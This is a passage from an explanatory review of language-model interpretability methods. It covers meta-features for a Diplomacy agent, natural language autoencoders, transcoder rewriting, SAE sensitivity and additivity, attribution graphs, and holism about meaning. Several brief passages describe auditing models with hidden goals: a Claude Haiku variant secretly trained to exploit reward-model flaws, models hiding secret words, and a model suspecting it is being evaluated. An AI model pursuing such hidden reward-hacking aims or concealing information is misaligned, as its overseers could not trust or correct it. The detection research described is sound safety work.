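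The three approaches make different mistakes, so a count that stays similar under all of them is more credible than one that depends on a single grouping.

### Meta-Autointerp

Researchers can also ask a language model to do the grouping. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach, which they call *Meta-Autointerp*, to study how an AI agent changed during training. The agent, based on the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B, was learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. The features came from running the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, so the results describe the agent's behaviour, not its internal features.

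The main analysis covered 900 games from 25 batches of training:

1. Run the transcripts through Gemma and record which of about 262,000 features from a middle layer are active on the agent's own output.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature's activation correlates with the training batch.
3. Have a language model describe the features with the strongest trends and rate each one from 1 to 5 for the consistency of its tokens, the consistency of its contexts, and its interestingness. An interestingness of 5 means that the feature reveals a bug, a failure or an important learned behaviour, and 1 means that it only reflects formatting or punctuation.
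4. Discard features with an interestingness below 3.
5. Have a language model sort the rest into four to eight themes, keeping features that rise during training apart from those that fall.
6. Turn each group, or *meta-feature*, into a hypothesis about how the agent changes.

For example, the method combined four features, including ones for Napoleon and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Because the method selects features by their trends and how interesting they are, it can't estimate how common a type of feature is in the dictionary.

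The researchers compared these hypotheses with ones from single features and from language models that had summarised the games. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment judged whether each hypothesis was helpful. In a separate test, the researchers gave three language models two passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked them to identify the later one. A hypothesis passed if showing it to the models made them significantly more accurate.

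| Source of hypotheses | Mean helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Passed with language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the summaries did worst in the test. Grouping seems to have helped, although the grouping prompt also required three to five sentences with specific words and phrases, so the extra detail may have helped the judges. Dropping the interestingness filter made little difference to the meta-features' pass rate, and neither did changing which of three Gemma layers the features came from.

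If a hypothesis was that a behaviour increases during training, Yan and colleagues took the late passage from places where the relevant feature was active and chose the early one at random. A judge could therefore succeed by looking for the behaviour, even if it was just as common early in training. When the researchers chose both passages at random, the average gain in accuracy for features was 7 percentage points instead of 8, so this selection may not have mattered much. But they don't report that comparison separately for meta-features.

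Next, 32 volunteers attempted the same task with 12 hypotheses from meta-features and 6 from summaries. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time. Seven of the meta-feature hypotheses came out above this baseline, led by one about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain", with which every answer was right. The other five came out below it:

- proposing explicit exchanges of favours (46%)
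- proposing formal non-aggression pacts (33%)
- producing corrupted text (29%)
- making fewer errors with tools (25%)
- negotiating in foreign languages (20%)

Of the hypotheses from summaries, only an increasing focus on attacking Germany helped.

The foreign-language hypothesis improved the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28. Several of the pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language, so they could not use the hypothesis to judge those pairs. The results for individual hypotheses are also very uncertain, since each received at most about 15 answers on average. The published gains are all measured from the same baseline, so they don't account for some pairs being harder than others.

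Finally, the researchers added ten of the behaviours, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a significant difference (t = 2.91), but their means and standard deviations give t ≈ 2.06 for the ten games per condition they describe, just short of the usual 5% threshold. Twenty games per condition would give the published value. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, also match hypotheses from the summaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of meta-features.

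### Describing a whole activation in words

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) skip single features and describe a whole residual stream vector in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training improves both together, and measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

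FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

They evaluated NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what information a vector should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification task with Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers point out that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results therefore show that training makes NLAs more informative, but not that NLAs are better than other methods.

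A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the models that score answers during training. AI agents with an NLA could discover the objective without access to the training data, and SAEs didn't reliably help. But the result depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the scoring models, while those from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

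The explanations also contain many false claims about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they usually have no independent record of what a model was "thinking", so they can't calculate an error rate for claims about that.

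A good reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify a vector and still describe it wrongly. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, summarised in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports this. An NLA that started out writing implausible explanations ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version.

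Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims with false alternatives one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. For an NLA based on Qwen-2.5-7B, the change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. But the reconstruction also held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and failed when Dingeto masked their content words, which suggests that it relies more on the gist of an explanation than on its details.

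*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that penalising false claims during a short final phase of training made claims about the text more accurate. Applying the penalty throughout training made the explanations vague. For example, a named student event became "academic event or presentation". The study also found evidence that explanations can contain information the model can't easily report. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from NLA explanations than from the essay itself.

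An NLA describes one vector at a time, so a claim about the model requires a way to combine descriptions. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated suspicion. This rule magnifies small error rates. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and a 1% chance would raise that to 39%. In practice, the rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never mentioned being tested. The researchers recommend using these rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model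 believes it is being tested.

Averaging the vectors before describing them takes less compute, but the best number of tokens to average depends on what information is sought. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover a word that a model had learned to conceal, but made it easier to detect signs that the model had made something up, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

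Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to describing a model as a whole. They subtract the original model's vectors from those of a fine-tuned version and use an NLA to describe the difference. They tested this on models that had each learned to hide a single secret word, and recovered the word for most of them. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, can change many things at once.

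## How much of a model's behaviour do its single features explain?

If the descriptions of a layer's features are good enough, we should be able to replace the layer with outputs computed from the descriptions alone and get nearly the same behaviour. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Paulo and Belrose tried this with one MLP in Pythia-160M.

### Running a layer from its descriptions

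The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the MLP in the model's sixth layer, with 32 features active on each token.
2. Generate a one-sentence description of every feature.
3. Show Llama 3 8B a passage and one description, and ask how strongly the feature should be active on the last token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Repeat this for every feature.
4. Correct the predictions for systematic errors, keep the 32 largest, and run them through the transcoder's decoder.
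5. Put the result into Pythia in place of the MLP's output, and measure how well Pythia predicts the next token.

For 10,000 passages, this took 327 million predictions. To make the damage easier to interpret, Paulo and Belrose compared the altered model with versions of Pythia saved earlier in training:

| What replaces the MLP's output | The model predicts about as well as one trained on |
|---|---|
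| The transcoder, with its real activations | 25% of the data |
| The transcoder, with activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of the data |
| Zero | Roughly the same, 10–15% |

Setting the output to zero doesn't break the model, because the residual stream still carries what the other layers wrote. But a zero output contains no information about the text, so the descriptions did about as well as no information. The result was similar for an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer.

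Zero isn't a neutral baseline, either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's normal resting state to be zero, and that many researchers substitute its average output instead. If the average does less damage than zero, the descriptions would look even worse compared with it.

### Why good descriptions can fail together

Detection scores come from balanced tests, here with 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. In ordinary text, a typical feature in this transcoder is active on about one token in a thousand (32 / 32,768).

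Suppose Llama correctly recognises 90% of the cases where a feature is active and 99% of those where it isn't. Its detection score would be an excellent 0.945. On any one token, it would correctly identify about 29 of the 32 active features, but it would also wrongly predict that about 327 of the 32,736 inactive features were active. Only 8% of its positive predictions would be right. For half of them to be right, it would need to recognise inactive features 99.9% of the time. It actually did so around 80% of the time, which would produce about 6,500 false positives per token.

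The correction in step 4 removes most of these. It rescales each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as the feature's real activations. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This also removes many correct predictions, but without it the altered model performed like one that had barely been trained.

The tie with zero may be partly due to a shortage of data for this step. A version with a more accurate target distribution beat zero, and Paulo and Belrose expect that ten times as many calibration passages would help in the same way, but they didn't check because of the cost. They also found that replacing the features that had the best detection scores did less damage than replacing random ones. So the scores help identify better descriptions, but even descriptions with high scores are far less accurate than running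 a layer requires.

Natural language autoencoders do better at turning text into activity, but their task is easier. They produce each description from the vector being described, whereas Paulo and Belrose fixed their descriptions in advance and had to predict the activity on new text. A description can be accurate for one vector without being enough to predict when the same activity will occur again.

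### Features that miss part of their concept

A feature can also fail to match its concept even if its description is reasonable. Suppose 400 passages in a sample mention watermelons, and a feature is active on 100 passages, 95 of which mention them. The feature's *precision*, the share of its active passages that mention watermelons, is 95%, but its *coverage*, the share of watermelon passages on which it is active, is only 95/400, or about 24%. A detection test would barely reveal the low coverage, because few of the randomly chosen inactive passages in the test would mention watermelons.

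*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a feature's coverage without relying on a description of the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu prompt GPT-4.1-mini with 15 short excerpts that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these ten texts that activate it.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. They describe these 82 as "many interpretable features", but they are 6% of the group. The failures seem to be real. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had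 activated it.

The 6% applies only to the features that remained after two exclusions. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the excerpt was cut to ten tokens on either side. These rules removed 79% of the sampled features, probably including many that depend on distant context.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One likely reason is feature absorption, which leaves gaps in what general features cover. At a fixed width, sensitivity was higher when more of the SAE's features could be active at once.

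Incomplete coverage could explain some of the false alarms in the rewriting experiment. If Llama were told that a feature responds to watermelons, it would predict activity for all 400 passages and be wrong about 305. But the sensitivities that Tian and colleagues found are too high for this to be the main cause. If 32 features are active on a token and each covers 85% of its concept, about 32 / 0.85 = 38 features would fit the text, so incomplete coverage would add only about six false alarms. Most of the thousands of false alarms must come from descriptions that are too broad or from Llama's own mistakes. Tian and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when adding automated descriptions to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt made the texts it wrote less likely to activate the features.

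### What reconstruction leaves out

Even perfect descriptions can only explain the activity that the features capture. Using the transcoder's real activations made Pythia comparable to a model trained on a quarter of the data, and inserting the SAE into the residual stream made it comparable to one trained on only 10%. The damage is less severe than these comparisons suggest, because a model learns fastest early in training, but it comes from replacing just one layer.

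Variance explained is a poor measure of how much an SAE's errors change the model's behaviour. Suppose a vector has a component of size 10 along a direction that later layers don't use, and a component of size 1 along the direction that determines whether the model answers yes or no. An SAE that captures only the first component has an error of 1² / (10² + 1²), or about 1%, so it explains about 99% of the variance even though it loses the component that determines the answer.

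### When effects don't add up

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if features a and b are both active. Removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the single effects add up to 2, but removing both reduces the output by only 1. If instead either feature is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so the single effects add up to 0, but removing both reduces the output by 1.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token, remove various subsets of them, and record a score for the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers the correct verb form. Everything else in the vector stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then find the additive formula that best predicts the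 score, with one fixed contribution per feature. The *SAE additivity residual* is the share of the variation that this formula can't explain:

SAR₁ = (average squared error of the best additive formula) / (variance of the score over all subsets)

Here is the calculation for the two-feature AND:

| Features kept | Output | Best additive prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
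| a only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| b only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

The variance of the output is 0.1875, so SAR₁ = 0.0625 / 0.1875 = 0.33. The separate contributions of single features therefore explain two-thirds of the variance, even for a pure AND. SAR₂ also includes a separate contribution from every pair of features, which reduces the residual here to 0.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues tried 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features, fitting the formulas to 256 and testing them on the other 128. They studied six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the additive formula explained about 92% to 98% of the variation. Adding pairs improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but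 the additive formula already ranked them well (the average correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996).

The figures of 92% to 98% cover only the variation caused by 16 features at one token, with the rest of the model's activity held in place. They don't measure how much of the model's overall behaviour single features explain. The fitted contributions are also averages over many subsets, so researchers couldn't have obtained them by removing each feature once from the intact model. The experiment doesn't use descriptions of the features, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the contributions from what the features seem to mean.

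To find out whether the additivity has anything to do with the SAE, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. With three contributions A, B and C, one such set of mixtures is

(2B + 2C − A) / 3, (2A + 2C − B) / 3 and (2A + 2B − C) / 3

The random mixtures still add up to A + B + C and cover the same directions, but each one blends all three features. The SAE's own features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE's features and 0.120 for the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were nearly identical, at 0.065 and 0.066. The SAE therefore finds units whose effects are easier to add, though the advantage varies a lot.

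Interactions also became less important with depth. SAR₁ fell between the earliest and latest layers tested in eight of nine comparisons. For recalling facts in Mistral, it fell from 0.266 to 0.055. The exception was copying a name in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. But SAR₁ also fell for the random mixtures in eight of the nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend isn't specific to the features. Near the end of the model, fewer layers remain in which effects could interact. If the remaining computation were linear, SAR₁ would be exactly 0 for any way of dividing up the vector. A late feature can therefore have complicated triggers even if its effect simply adds to those of other features.

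Effects add less well when researchers steer a model at several layers. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for layers 12 to 30 of Llama, switched on different combinations, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. In five of the 14 subjects, however, the formula with pairs predicted the results of new combinations less accurately than the additive one. In a smaller version of the experiment, the additive formula left 26% of the variation unexplained with six directions and 79% with 20. A result for 16 features may therefore underestimate the interactions among the hundreds of thousands in a whole model.

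Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more additive effects. For six SAEs trained at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, Ma and colleagues compared each prompt's reconstruction error with how often the additive formula predicted the wrong direction for an effect. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01, whereas SAR₁'s correlations with the same error rate were between 0.27 and 0.43. Choosing an SAE by variance explained may therefore not select the one whose single-feature effects are most informative.

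### Tracing how features act on each other

Attribution graphs are the best evidence that researchers can explain behaviour by building up from features, because they include the connections between features, which descriptions of single features leave out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using *cross-layer transcoders*. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

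Replacing every MLP with these features gives a *replacement model*. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were moderately hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Unlike Paulo and Belrose's replacement, this one covers all the layers, but it uses real activations instead of ones predicted from descriptions.

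The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 21.7%, with 235 active features. Small errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they therefore add the error back at every layer and token. They also keep the original model's attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

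The graph shows how tokens, features and these *error nodes* influence each other and the output. A connection's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Nothing in the graph leads into an error node, so any influence that starts at one is unexplained.

One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features works out the last digit from 6 and 9, others estimate the rough size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the last digit of 36, the model answered 98, so the size stayed about right but the last digit changed. The same intervention on the 9 gave 91. Replacing the 6 with another 9 would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but replacing the 9 with another 6 would have given 92.

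The addition example also shows why some features need several layers. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. Then its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5. So a feature for "the sum is 5" can't come directly from features for the separate numbers, and the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. This gives "more complex" a precise computational meaning, which component counts and nonlocality can't provide.

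### How far the graphs can be trusted

Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for how much of a graph comes from features. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from errors. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the tokens in the prompt. One of their representative graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because unexplained input accumulates along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% is explained across both.

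They tested the graphs by removing features from the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the squared error between them was already about 40%. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

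The method gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on the research. The interventions support particular mechanisms in the published examples, but those examples come from this minority of prompts and may be simpler than the model's usual behaviour. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

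A graph also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from. This gap matters most in the middle layers, where Liu and Deng found that features have their largest effects on attention.

A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the model too much. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers in the original model, the graph will not show this.

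Each graph describes only one prompt. To find connections that hold in general, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the fixed weights between features, but many of the strongest connections made no sense. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. Taking into account how often features are active together made the connections easier to interpret, but also gave importance to some with very small weights. The results were clearest when the researchers considered only features involved in addition. A general account of one narrow task therefore looks feasible, but researchers are still far from one for the whole model.

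### Are features parts of meanings?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model represents meanings by combining smaller parts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers two answers. On the *feature composition view*, the model's representation of "king" combines features such as male, royal and leader. On a *holistic* view, the model represents the meaning of "king" through its relations to other words, such as its closeness to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod favours the holistic view, but only as an account of how language models work, and it may not be true of human language.

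An SAE rebuilds a vector by adding features together, but this isn't enough to show that the vector is composed of those features. Grindrod offers an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you can reuse some of the columns to build other words. The columns are parts of the printed words, but not of their meanings. Random SAE baselines support the same point, since they explain a good deal of variance with directions that weren't learned. However, many features respond to recognisable topics, unlike the strips of paper, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of composition.

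Another objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means coloured plus something else, the something else must already pick out red. Anything red is coloured, so the part that means coloured is redundant. It's also unclear what would be left of "king" if the royal feature were only half as strong. Grindrod doesn't endorse any particular solution. The problem is serious for a theory of definitions, but less so for a theory of what a network computes. Researchers can halve a feature's activation and measure the effect, whether or not the result corresponds to a possible meaning. A separate colour feature could also be useful despite being redundant, since later layers wouldn't have to recognise each colour individually.

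Grindrod argues mainly that actual features don't look like basic ingredients. In a phrase from *Moby-Dick*, the word "growing" activates four features in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model: forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" captures most of the word's meaning, leaving little for the others to add. Grindrod also sampled 25 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B and found some for very specific topics, such as air conditioning in layer 0 and aviation regulations in layer 25.

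This is good evidence against treating the features in current dictionaries as basic meanings, but not against the existence of such meanings. How specific the features are depends on the dictionary's width. A small dictionary might have separate features for red, blue, circle and square, while a larger one might have a feature for red squares, because training favours activating one feature over two. Grindrod discusses this problem and a possible remedy, Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that some remain general. The features of these SAEs didn't look like basic meanings either, although the sample was again only 25. Both samples also rely on automated descriptions, which can make a feature that detects a word sound like one that detects a topic.

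Grindrod suggests that SAEs could even support *atomism*, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of all the others, because a dictionary is a flat list that doesn't record how its features are related. In the model itself, though, the weights connect the features, and attribution graphs trace some of those connections. These connections don't establish holism, since a feature could have its meaning independently and still affect others.

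Ma and colleagues show that the effects of features are often nearly additive, but this doesn't settle it either, because effects can add up even when meanings don't. A feature for "-ing" might contribute predictably to the next word without being part of the meaning of "growing".

To fit features into the holistic view, Grindrod proposes a network whose nodes are words and features, with stronger links between those closer in meaning. This relies on the model placing features with similar meanings near each other. The model does this for some features, but Lin and colleagues found others whose close neighbours have unrelated topics. If distance also reflects how much context a feature depends on, it isn't a simple measure of similarity in meaning.

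The network also needs a countable set of features. Since features are directions, there is always another direction between any two of them, so there could be infinitely many features. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This answer relies on intuition, but researchers could test it by gradually moving a model's activity from one feature's direction to another's and checking whether the model's behaviour changes smoothly or in jumps. Even if it changed in jumps, the number of nodes would still depend on the dictionary's width, so researchers would need some other way to decide which features to include in the network.
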